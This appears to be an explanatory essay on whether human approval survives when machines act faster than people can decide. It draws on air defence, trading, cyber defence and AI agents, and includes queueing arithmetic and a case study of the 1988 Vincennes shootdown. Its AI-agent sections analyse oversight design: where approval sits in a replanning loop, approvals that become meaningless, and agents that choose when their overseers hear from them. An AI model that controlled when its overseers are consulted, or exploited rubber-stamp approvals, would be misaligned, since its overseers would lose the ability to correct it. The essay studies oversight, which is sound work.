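# Speed and human approval in air defence, trading, cyber defence and AI agents

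## Four ways a person can control an automatic process

People control automatic systems by deciding, limiting or correcting what a machine does. The most familiar method is approval, in which the machine proposes an action and a person must say yes before it happens. The person needs time to notice the request, understand it and answer, and in some fields machines now act faster than anyone can do that.

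Three such fields have a record worth studying. In air and missile defence, computers track incoming aircraft and missiles and can recommend or launch an interceptor within seconds. In high-frequency trading, firms' programs place and cancel orders on exchanges in small fractions of a second. In automated cyber defence, software looks for signs of an intrusion and can cut off a machine, an account or a connection before an analyst sees the alert.

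Does human approval disappear when machines act faster than people can approve, and will it disappear from AI agents? An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, uses tools such as a command line, and changes its plan as results come in. The answer depends partly on the decision window, which is the time between first being able to know of a situation and the last moment at which acting still helps. The argument that speed will remove approval also has several premises, each of which can fail separately. Some terms need defining first, because people use "human control" for arrangements that work very differently when the person does nothing.

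### Approval, veto, preset limits and later review

Two tests tell the arrangements apart: when the person acts, and what happens if the person says nothing.

| Form of control | When the person acts | If the person says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the action | No action |
| Veto | While the action is pending or under way | The action happens |
| Preset limits | Before the machine starts work | The machine acts within the limits without asking |
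| Later review | After the action | The action stands, and the limits stay as they were |

Approval and veto can look much the same on an operator's screen, but an overloaded operator holds everything up under approval and lets everything through under veto. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, describes two air-defence systems that illustrate this. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, uses approval. It sends a recommended response to its operator, who must decide almost instantly whether to give the command to fire. The American C-RAM is a rapid-fire gun that destroys incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to the robotic-warfare writer Peter W. Singer, its operator has only a veto and about half a second to use it. But according to a US Army publication that Human Rights Watch also cites, a human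 operator certifies the target. If the operator is distracted, the gun fires unchecked on Singer's account, but on the Army's it doesn't fire and the rocket lands.

When a person sets limits in advance, they can decide at a time when there may be no hurry, but they decide without knowing the particular case. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the weapons it governs to complete an engagement within a timeframe and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or obtain further input from the operator, so the operator may still have to give approval when the weapon reaches its limits.

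The line between approving actions and setting limits is not perfectly sharp, since a person can approve several actions at once. Under the directive, the distinction depends on how specific the group is. Selecting one particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as choosing a target for a "semi-autonomous" weapon, but selecting a model of aircraft does not. Someone who approves a whole class has set a limit, even if the screen presents the choice as an approval.

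Later review requires a record of what the machine did. Smart Information Flow Technologies interprets the engineer Thomas Sheridan's widely used levels of automation as levels of authority. At level 7 the machine acts on its own but must report to the user, and at level 10 it has authority to act without prior approval. A report cannot undo an interceptor's hit, but it helps when someone can reverse the action, or when similar decisions will come up again and people can change the limits before then.

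### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on the subject uses different terms. Scharre and Horowitz's *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) describes a machine with a "human in the loop" as one that performs a function for a time, then stops and waits for human input. With a "human on the loop", the machine continues by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a "human out of the loop", nobody can intervene. "Human in the loop" corresponds to approval, and "human on the loop" to a veto.

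There is no "loop" term for preset limits or later review. A machine that works within carefully chosen limits and whose owners review its record every evening is called "out of the loop", just like one with no limits or review. The terms also don't indicate how good the supervision is. Human Rights Watch counts some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* similarly argues that information and decisions will often move too fast for a suitable intervention.

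The terms also leave open which loop is meant. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, identifies it as hostile and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, searches with its own radar and steers itself to the target. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, sees the appeal of the concept as a simple way to express how human activity relates to increasingly automated processes. One way to remove the ambiguity is to name the function each time, as Scharre and Horowitz recommend. In a self-driving car, for example, the car may do the steering, but the passenger still chooses the destination.

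One system can combine several forms of control. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) proposes three for agents that run rented computing systems. Access privileges would limit what an agent can do, high-stakes cases would be escalated to a person, and users could take over at any time through ordinary controls. In the terms of the table above, these are preset limits, approval and a veto.

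### One replanning loop, step by step

An agent that revises its own plans makes it harder to decide what a person should approve. In a replanning loop, an AI system acts, observes the result, revises its plan and acts again. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a web shop's checkout, which has started to return errors to half its customers.

The agent begins by observing the error logs, the memory charts and the list of recent changes, and finds that memory use has climbed since a new release that morning. It infers that the release probably leaks memory, and plans to restart the servers and then return to the previous release (a rollback). It acts by restarting the first server, then checks the result. The errors stop for two minutes and then return, although memory use is now normal. The leak no longer explains the failure, so the agent looks further and finds the database refusing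 connections. It revises its plan and now intends to close idle connections and raise the database's connection limit. The engineer's request did not mention the database.

Good human engineers work in much the same way. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents in network and service operations, describes incident response as repeated hypothesis testing with incomplete information. Agents can do this badly. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* describes an agent that often got stuck in a loop of repeated failures because of its own earlier mistakes.

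*Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026) describes an agent that repairs installations of the search software Elasticsearch with no person involved. Its loop starts every five minutes, and each run makes about 30 tool calls (single commands or queries) in about 150 seconds, or about one every five seconds. Its designers gave it access to the underlying host machine after an 18-hour outage, because the repair had required finding stale data on that machine from a separate database, Cassandra. Here too, the problem was outside the system the agent was maintaining.

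### Where approval could sit in the loop

The engineer could approve each action, each new plan, or only the goal and the limits. Some organisations leave even more to people. *ActionNex* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft system that recommends the next step during an outage and leaves people to carry it out. On eight real outages of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, 71.4 per cent of its recommendations matched reference sets of actions, and it found a little over half of the actions in those sets. People who followed every recommendation would have departed from the reference sets more than a quarter of the time, though not necessarily with harmful results.

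Approving each action lets the engineer stop any single step, which matters because ordinary repairs can do damage. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) gives two examples: restarting a service can corrupt its unfinished work, and rolling back a healthy copy of a service removes capacity just as demand rises. An engineer who knows that the checkout servers hold half-completed orders can refuse the restart. Because of such risks, most automated repair systems still depend on manual approval or narrow rules, according to the paper.

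The difficulty is review capacity, the number of decisions per hour that the available people can examine properly. At the Elasticsearch agent's pace, twelve runs an hour make about 360 tool calls, and a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each could examine only 120. Many of those calls presumably only read data, though, and reading a log rarely needs approval. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents in companies, works through a case in which an agent proposes to restart a component in live use. The software classifies the restart as a change to the live system, estimates how far the damage could spread, and sends high-impact actions to a person. The paper describes the result as "slightly slower" than an uncontrolled agent, but the scenario is invented and the speed was not measured.

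A person who approves each new plan gets far fewer requests. In the checkout example, the engineer would get two, one for the memory leak and one for the database. She would also see the agent's reasoning, which a request to restart a server does not show, and could reject a mistaken diagnosis before the agent spent an hour on it. But she could not stop a step that became dangerous after she approved the plan, such as a rollback after demand has jumped.

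Someone must also decide when a revision is large enough to count as a new plan. If the agent decides, it controls when the engineer hears from it. *Safe Remediation* goes partly in that direction by having the software choose between acting, handing over to a person, gathering evidence and doing nothing, and optimise that choice under limits on risk. Whether the software asks a person then depends partly on how well it estimates the risk.

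Approving only the goal and limits takes no human time during the repair. The engineer might allow restarts and rollbacks, one server at a time, and forbid any change to the database. These limits prevent whole classes of action in advance, including some that she would have been too busy to catch as they happened. They do not prevent a permitted action that is wrong in this case, such as the restart that loses the orders. They may also prevent the right fix, since here the fault is in the database. Limits that confined the agent to Elasticsearch would have kept it away from the Cassandra data in the same way.

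Software can make preset limits more precise. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes running each repair first in a simulated copy of the system. The software predicts how far any damage would spread and allows the repair on the live service only if its confidence that the repair can be reversed is high enough. This check happens at the moment of action, but no person has to make it. People only set the thresholds, so by the test of silence this is still a preset limit.

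Published scales of agent autonomy draw the same boundary, though not always clearly. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates agents that take consequential actions only after approval (level A2) from agents that act alone within a bounded grant of authority (level A3), but A2 also accepts "equivalent external confirmation" in place of a person's approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has a level at which the user is an "approver", but the agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval, and the user may set in advance the conditions under which it asks. That level combines approval for some actions with preset limits for the rest.

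### What it would mean for approval to give way

People who say that human approval will give way to speed may mean any of three events, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One way to remove an approval requirement is repeal, in which whoever made the rule withdraws it. Comparing the old and new texts can establish a repeal, but there must have been a rule to begin with. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials and commentators often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard. Practice can also change without a repeal. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, American planners revised their targeting doctrine in April 2026 and now envisage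 a move from people initiating actions to AI initiating them "with human monitoring". If the monitors can stop an action in time, this move would replace approval with a veto. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Another possibility is that the rule stays but approval becomes a formality. The person must still approve each request, and always does, because they have no means of doing otherwise. Approval is informed only if the person had enough time and information to refuse for good reason. The rule reads the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how long the person had, what they could see, and how often anyone refused. Even then, a low refusal rate is ambiguous, because a very good machine would also produce one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing "meaningless approvals" among the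 open problems for agents whose users act as approvers. Approvals can become meaningless because of speed or volume. A reviewer who receives three times as many requests as she can examine must either let the queue grow or approve some without reading them.

A person can also approve limits instead of single actions. They may spend weeks deciding, but they approve a whole class of actions before anyone knows the circumstances of each one. Whether this is a loss depends on how well the limits fit the cases that later arise, and on whether anyone reviews the results and corrects the limits. For example, an engineer who allows an AI agent to restart servers one at a time has approved every such restart it makes that night. She may have decided more carefully than she would have at three in the morning with an error message in front of her, but she has given up the chance to notice that one of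 the servers is holding a customer's order.

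## How to tell whether there is time for a human decision

Simple arithmetic can often show whether a person had enough time for an informed approval. A single case may leave too little time, or cases may arrive faster than the available people can examine them. These problems need separate checks, because a team with hours to answer each request can still fall behind if too many arrive, and an operator with only one request may have seconds to answer it.

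### Fitting one decision into its window

Approval fits if four times add up to no more than the decision window:

time to present the case + time to assess it + time to decide + time to carry out the action ≤ decision window

Presenting the case includes everything the machine does before a person can judge it: detecting an event, checking that it is real, displaying it and getting somebody's attention. Assessing means finding out whether the proposed action is right. Carrying out the action lasts until it takes effect, so it includes the flight of an interceptor. Assessment is the easiest step to skip because an operator can press a button without it. A system can therefore seem to leave enough time for a human decision when the operator only has time to press the button.

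If the four times add up on average to the length of the window, roughly half of all decisions will come too late. A designer who wants approval to arrive in time in nearly every case has to plan for slow decisions, for example by comparing the window with the total time that only one decision in twenty exceeds.

If a person needs more time to decide than is available, the request expires and the machine does not act. That is harmless if the request was to delete old log files, but not if it was to intercept an incoming missile.

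### A missile coming over the horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them, so a missile flying just above the sea stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. The distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first see it is about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

with both heights in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves in ordinary air. For an antenna 20 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, the square roots are 4.47 and 2.24, which gives about 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 900 m/s it needs 31 seconds.

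The crew does not get all of that time. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 km away, its interceptor averages 600 m/s, and its computers need 10 seconds to confirm the track and prepare the launch. These are illustrative round numbers, not a real ship's figures.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 31 s |
| From the horizon to 5 km away | 75 s | 25 s |
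| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | 8 s | 8 s |
| Computers' time | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for a person | 57 s | 7 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the total warning time to a third, but it cuts the time left for a person to decide to about an eighth, because the interceptor and the computers take as long as before. Even this is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon, although reflections from the waves can hide it for longer. The calculation also allows for only one shot. Against the faster missile, the ship could not fire, check the result and hit the missile with a second shot before it came within 5 km, even without human approval.

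### How long people take to recognise and decide

Some tasks have been measured to take people more than ten times as long as others, so whether 57 seconds or 7 seconds is enough depends on what the person has to do.

Some of the shortest response times come from driving. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) tested how drivers respond to an automated car's suggestions. They took no more than 3.5 seconds on average to press a key after a suggestion. The paper also cites earlier research in which drivers took over control in 2.5 to 3 seconds on average. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compared mean take-over times from 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a take-over, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. They were slower when they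 were holding a device such as a phone.

Martens and Zhang, two of the same researchers, later described limits of this evidence in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020). They note that the participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the studies' means can hide individuals who took much longer. The meta-analysis also measured how fast drivers took over, but not how well. This is a serious gap for approval, because approving quickly is worth little if the person has not checked anything.

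Pilots need longer to avoid another aircraft. The FAA's *AC 90-48D CHG 1*, a circular from the US aviation regulator, puts the average person's time from seeing an object to avoiding it at 12.5 seconds. Seeing it takes 0.1 seconds and recognising it as an aircraft takes 1 second. Realising that it is on a collision course takes much longer, another 5 seconds according to AOPA's *Training Tip*, an article from a pilots' association. The remaining steps take 6.4 seconds.

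*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to air defence. Volunteers watched a simulated radar screen and classified moving objects as hostile or not. They clicked on an object to see its speed, altitude, origin and other details, then applied a decision tree that the researchers had given them. In preliminary trials this took 9 to 15 seconds per object on average. The volunteers were members of the public, and trained crews might be faster. But the volunteers had a rule to follow and no lives depended on their answers, so real decisions might take longer.

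Making a new plan takes much longer than classifying an object. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Unexpected events forced them to change the plan 7 times in one session and 13 times in the other. Participants took an average of 81.5 seconds (standard deviation 57.6) from selecting a drone in difficulty to sending it a solution. The researchers caution that, with so few participants, the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

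The same experiment shows why the window has to start when someone could first know of a problem. Delays averaged 35 seconds when a drone waited for the operator to deal with another drone, but 264 seconds when the operator had not realised that it needed attention. A request for approval can shorten the second kind of delay by alerting the operator, but only if the software detects the problem. One version of the software armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even with this version, unnoticed problems contributed to a 36 per cent fall in the estimated number of drones one person could control.

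Interruptions also add to the time. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), a study of simulated drone control, operators without a decision aid took a median of 4 seconds to make their first simple decision after an interruption and 11 seconds to make their first complex one. An eye-tracking aid made no statistically significant difference.

On these figures, 57 seconds is plenty of time to classify a radar contact by a fixed rule, but less than drone operators needed on average to work out a new plan. Seven seconds is below the range of times in the radar experiment. A person could press a button in that time, as the driving studies suggest, but could not check much first. More time does not guarantee a good decision. The crew of the American warship Vincennes had minutes to decide before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

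### When requests form a queue

The other condition is that reviewers can keep up with the requests. The number of requests per hour, multiplied by the average minutes each takes to review, must stay below the total minutes reviewers have available in that hour. One reviewer who averages 90 seconds a case can examine at most 40 an hour.

A manager might conclude that 38 requests an hour are manageable. But requests arrive in clumps and some cases take much longer than others, so a queue forms even when capacity exceeds demand. The reviewer cannot save up the minutes she spent idle before the clump arrived. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from request to answer is

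1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

At 30 requests an hour, this is 1/(40 − 30) of an hour, or 6 minutes. At 38 requests an hour, it is 30 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to an answer | Answers that take over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3 min | 4% |
| 30 | 75% | 6 min | 19% |
| 36 | 90% | 15 min | 51% |
| 38 | 95% | 30 min | 72% |
| 39 | 97.5% | 60 min | 85% |

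The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that one reviewer takes the requests in order without a break, that nobody withdraws a request, and that the queue has run long enough for the average wait to level off. If an AI agent failed and kept asking for permission to try something else, its requests would not be independent, and they would come in clumps that made waits longer. Waits would be shorter than the model predicts if review times varied less.

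The time needed to present the case includes time spent in the queue, so the two conditions interact. With a 10-minute window and 30 requests an hour, about one request in five gets its answer too late, even though the reviewer is idle a quarter of the time. Some of that idle time is also useful for maintaining performance. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, a level the reviewer in the example reaches at 28 requests an hour.

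When a reviewer is near the limit, small differences between machines can greatly change the time to an answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76 per cent, one needed human review in 39.2 per cent of cases and the other in 29.6 per cent. If each handled 100 cases an hour and sent these to the reviewer in the example, the mean time to an answer would be 75 minutes for the first system and just under 6 for the second.

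Mistakes that return for correction also use up capacity. If a fifth of all reviewed cases come back for another review, thirty new requests an hour become 37.5 reviews an hour, and the mean time to settle a case rises from 6 minutes to 30. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of teams that check AI output, includes such rework. In the model, AI can reduce the average human time per task and still increase the average wait, because a few failures take up a very large amount of attention. AI can enable an overloaded team to keep up only if reviewing its work and correcting the errors that slip through take less human time than doing the task by hand.

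At 40 requests an hour or more, the queue in the example never reaches a stable length. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes handling such overload by admitting only as many cases as the reviewers have time for. This protects the quality of each review, but if demand keeps growing at a steady rate and review capacity does not grow, the share of cases that reach a person falls towards zero.

Without a cap, reviewers may hurry or leave cases unfinished. In the radar experiment, Kaza and colleagues found that their results fit fairly well with a simple model in which a person spends 12 seconds on each object and finishes ten in two minutes, and the software classifies the rest at random. With 15 objects, the model predicts that about 75 per cent of hostile objects will be correctly identified and about 20 per cent of harmless ones will be wrongly called hostile. Someone who followed the decision tree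 correctly would get 87 and 4.6 per cent. The researchers' automatic classifier, which used a simpler tree, got 81 and 18 per cent, so under the model, sending all 15 objects to a person would give worse results than using the classifier alone. The size of this effect depends on the random guesses, which were a feature of the experiment. The researchers also excluded 10 of the 28 participants because they had completed less than 55 per cent of their tasks, so the results leave out the slowest people.

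One remedy is to choose which cases a person sees. In a second experiment, with 14 valid participants, Kaza and colleagues had the software refer the objects for which human judgement would most reduce the expected loss from errors. The total loss was lower than when the software referred a fixed number regardless of the data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for AI agents. If requests exceed it, the system would have to slow down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. The framework also recommends adding known errors to the requests to test whether reviewers are still checking.

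### Hard deadlines, races and costs of waiting

To know whether anyone can lengthen a decision window, one has to know what sets it.

A hard deadline is one that physical events fix, as in the missile example. Adding reviewers does little for a single missile, but earlier detection helps. Raising the ship's antenna from 20 m to 40 m would give the person 15 seconds instead of 7 against the faster missile. A radar on an aircraft at 1,000 m could in principle detect the missile about 140 km away, which would leave the person more than two minutes. Staying further from the launch site may also give the ship more warning, provided that some sensor can detect the launch. A faster interceptor would help much less, because its flight takes only 8 seconds in the example.

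A decision has a race deadline when a rival can gain by acting first. If two trading firms notice the same underpriced share, the firm whose order arrives first gets it, and a firm that waits for a person's approval will usually lose to one that does not. The time for a decision shrinks whenever the rival gets faster. Earlier detection helps only until the rival has it too. An agreed rule can remove the advantage of speed. In an auction that opens all sealed bids at noon, nobody gains by bidding at nine, so every bidder has the morning to think. Such a rule works only if rivals cannot profit by evading it, so somebody has to be able to enforce it. A firm can also accept losing some races.

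In other cases, the loss grows with delay, but there is no point after which acting is useless. For example, if customers try to place 600 orders an hour at the web shop whose checkout fails for half of them, the shop loses five orders a minute, but a repair is still worth making after an hour. People sometimes call such cases too fast for human approval when they mean that delay causes large losses. One can compare those losses with the harm that approval prevents.

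Suppose that one restart in twenty would destroy 1,000 half-completed orders, and that a reviewer would always catch those restarts. Approval then saves an average of 50 orders per restart. This makes it worthwhile at 30 requests an hour, when the 6-minute wait loses 30 orders, but not at 38, when the half-hour wait loses 150. A second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the half-hour wait to about 2 minutes and the loss to about 10 orders. But if the reviewers caught only half of the harmful restarts, approval would save 25 orders per restart, fewer than the 30 lost during even the 6-minute wait.

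## The Vincennes in 1988 and approval without time to check

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, mistook the Airbus for an attacking fighter and approved the launch by turning a key. Human approval was still part of the process, so the case shows how it can fail when time is short.

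The fullest record is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each added a review. All three had the crew's testimony and the tapes from the ship's computers, but they disagreed about how much some of the errors mattered.

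### Seven minutes from detection to launch

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The table lists the main events alongside the altitudes recorded on the ship's tapes. Distances are in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

| Time (UTC) | Distance from ship | Altitude on the tapes | Event |
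|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 ft | The radar detects the aircraft, and the crew label it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | The crew report a military transponder code and label the aircraft an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 miles | about 7,000 ft | The ship tells the regional commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles | about 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire |
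| 06:53 | 15 miles | about 11,000 ft | Reports of falling altitude reach Rogers soon afterwards |
| 06:54:05 | about 11.5 miles | about 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits the airliner |

Crowe put the closing speed at 5 to 6 miles a minute, at which an aircraft takes 100 to 120 seconds to get from 20 miles away to 10. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, and his air-defence adviser urged him to do so, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm it was a fighter. By waiting until the aircraft was about 11.5 miles away, he gained roughly 80 seconds.

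The officers' figures for the whole episode differ slightly. Crist counted 7 minutes 5 seconds from detection to the decision, and Fogarty 7 minutes 8 seconds from detection to the missile's impact, which came 38 seconds after Rogers turned the key. Crist's figure fits a count starting at exactly 06:47:00, while Fogarty's implies that the radar first detected the aircraft about half a minute later. The decision therefore came about six and a half to seven minutes after detection.

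Rogers had less time than that. He learned of a possible threat 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided, according to Fogarty, or "some four minutes" before, according to Crist. Crowe said he had less than five minutes. Crist put the final window at under a minute, as the aircraft approached ten miles. The first report of falling altitude came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. Crist placed the aircraft nine miles away when Rogers decided, but the tapes show it at 12 miles five seconds earlier.

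Launching a missile also used up some of the time available to decide. The crew needed 17 seconds after the key turned to get a missile off the ship, and the missile flew for 21 seconds. Crowe explained that Rogers had to act before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles, to leave room for further shots and stay out of range of the Maverick, an air-to-surface missile. But Fogarty listed the Maverick's range as up to 13 miles, so the ship was already within reach when Rogers fired. The ten-mile limit was a judgement about acceptable risk, and the last useful moment to fire depended on which weapon, if any, the aircraft carried.

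### Why the crew expected an attack

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 of the ship's crew. The Navy then gave its commanders in the Gulf revised rules of engagement. As Crowe summarised them in the U.S. Department of Defense report, commanders did not have to be shot at before responding, and they had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. The rules still required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before firing on it, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent.

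A local instruction went further by requiring crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". The airliner therefore had this label before anyone made a mistake about it. The crew also knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, that Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April, and that intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only 2 were commercial. Ships challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but they show what a crew had learned to expect from a radio challenge.

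The airliner's failure to answer the ship's warnings counted against it, but this was weak evidence because an attacker and a pilot who had not heard the warnings would both stay silent. The ship called on the military distress frequency, where the Navy's briefing had said commercial aircraft would not reply. It also called on the international distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to that while he climbed and talked to air traffic control. American ships had a single radio that could reach civilian controllers. They kept it on the international distress frequency, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour. Repeating the warnings therefore used up time and did little to show whether the pilot was hostile or had not heard them.

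### What the Aegis system left to people

The ship's combat system, Aegis, detected and tracked aircraft by radar, collected their transponder replies, shared tracks with other ships and controlled the missiles. Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which remained "a matter for human judgment".

Launching also took several people. As the airliner approached, one operator tried more than 20 times to get the system to assign a guidance radar to it, but each attempt failed because the officer coordinating air defence had not completed the authorisation. The officer kept pressing "engage" without first selecting a weapon, and did not get the sequence right until three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. The approval mechanism worked as intended in that it prevented a launch until the right people had approved it, but it could not check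 whether their reasons were correct.

One of those reasons came from a transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code. Military aircraft can reply in Mode II, and both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 sent an ordinary Mode III code from take-off until the missile hit. But the sailor responsible for identifying aircraft saw a Mode II code, 1100, on a separate indicator at his console. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code, so he announced an F-14.

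Fogarty attributes the reading to the indicator's range setting. The indicator received replies from one chosen distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand. The sailor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and then didn't change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the indicator was still set to receive replies from the airport after the airliner had moved on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. Nobody ever confirmed which aircraft it was. The main Aegis computers never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner, and the crew did not see the code again after the first minutes of the flight.

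At about 06:51 an officer stood up and told Rogers, correctly, that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew also had a list of airline flights. Flight 655 was on the schedule but took off 27 minutes late. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, adds that the sailor who checked the list found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark and the airport was in a different time zone.

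### An altitude that rose on the display and fell in the reports

The tapes show that the airliner climbed throughout its flight. Yet the petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator reported several times that it was descending, and Crist found that the man was eventually shouting. Several others later remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet, when it was actually above 12,000. One of them was probably recalling a figure from after the missile hit, when the wreck was falling through that altitude.

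Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how so many people could remember something the display had not shown. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who expects a certain course of events unconsciously makes new data fit it. The coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking, and attacking aircraft often descend, so he may have perceived a descent. The explanation is plausible but hard to test. The two specialists arrived in Bahrain after the hearings had closed and were explaining a mismatch the investigators had already found.

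Fogarty also considered a simpler mistake, that the coordinator might have read out only the distance or mixed up distance and altitude on his display. A listener who heard "eleven, ten, nine" could have mistaken miles for thousands of feet.

Rogers preferred another explanation, based on track numbers. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, gave it 4131. The linked computers kept 4131, and by 06:51 the number 4474 belonged to an American aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was correct for the American aircraft.

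Dotterway's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), supports this explanation. She compared the tapes statistically with the crew's recollections and concluded that the failure to tell two aircraft apart mattered more than stress. Her sources included interviews with Rogers, who had an interest in the question. The tapes partly support his account. An operator called up track 4474 for five seconds when it was flying at 448 knots, and crew members later remembered the airliner at about 445 knots, although it never flew faster than 385 before the missile hit. But the computers dropped track 4474 less than a minute after the operator called it up, and the coordinator was still reporting a descent later, when the airliner was within 15 miles. The mix-up may therefore explain the remembered speed but not all of the coordinator's reports.

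The cause remains uncertain, but anyone who called up track 4131 on a console would have caught all of these mistakes, because they would have seen its altitude increasing.

### Which condition of informed approval failed

Rogers did not have the information he needed to give informed approval. He wrongly believed that the aircraft had sent a military code and was descending towards him, although the ship's computers held the correct data on both points.

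The captain's large display could not show altitude, and he was concentrating on the gunboats and a jammed gun. He relied on an officer beside him who acted as his air-defence adviser. Crist found that this officer had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but accepted the coordinator's reports without looking. The officer later testified that he had "no reason to doubt them". He also had to speak for the ship on the radio link to the regional commander, which Fogarty thought had made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently. The officer formally coordinating air defence was inexperienced, so in Crist's view the ship had lost a second check.

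The crew had enough time for that check, because 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision. Reading one altitude should take less than the 9 to 15 seconds that Kaza and colleagues' volunteers needed to classify an object.

Rogers did not have enough time to establish what the aircraft was. No American fighter was close enough to look at it, and a climbing aircraft could still have been hostile. Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack within that distance, and he doubted that the altitude report had been decisive. Crist thought the report "may have been pivotal". Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and wrote that a captain who had relied only on the system's data "might not have engaged". On Fogarty's view, a check of a few seconds could have given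 Rogers a good reason to keep waiting, though not certainty.

Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the regional commander, gave a second approval for the engagement and told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and relied on the Vincennes's mistaken description of the aircraft as an F-14, so his approval did not provide an independent check.

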